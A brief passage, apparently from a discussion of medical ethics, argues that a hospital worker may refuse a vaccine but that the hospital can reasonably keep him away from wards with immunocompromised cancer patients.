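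His refusal may put other people at risk, though. If he works in a hospital, he has the final say about whether to get a vaccine, but if he declines, the hospital can reasonably keep him off wards with cancer patients whose immune systems are weak.
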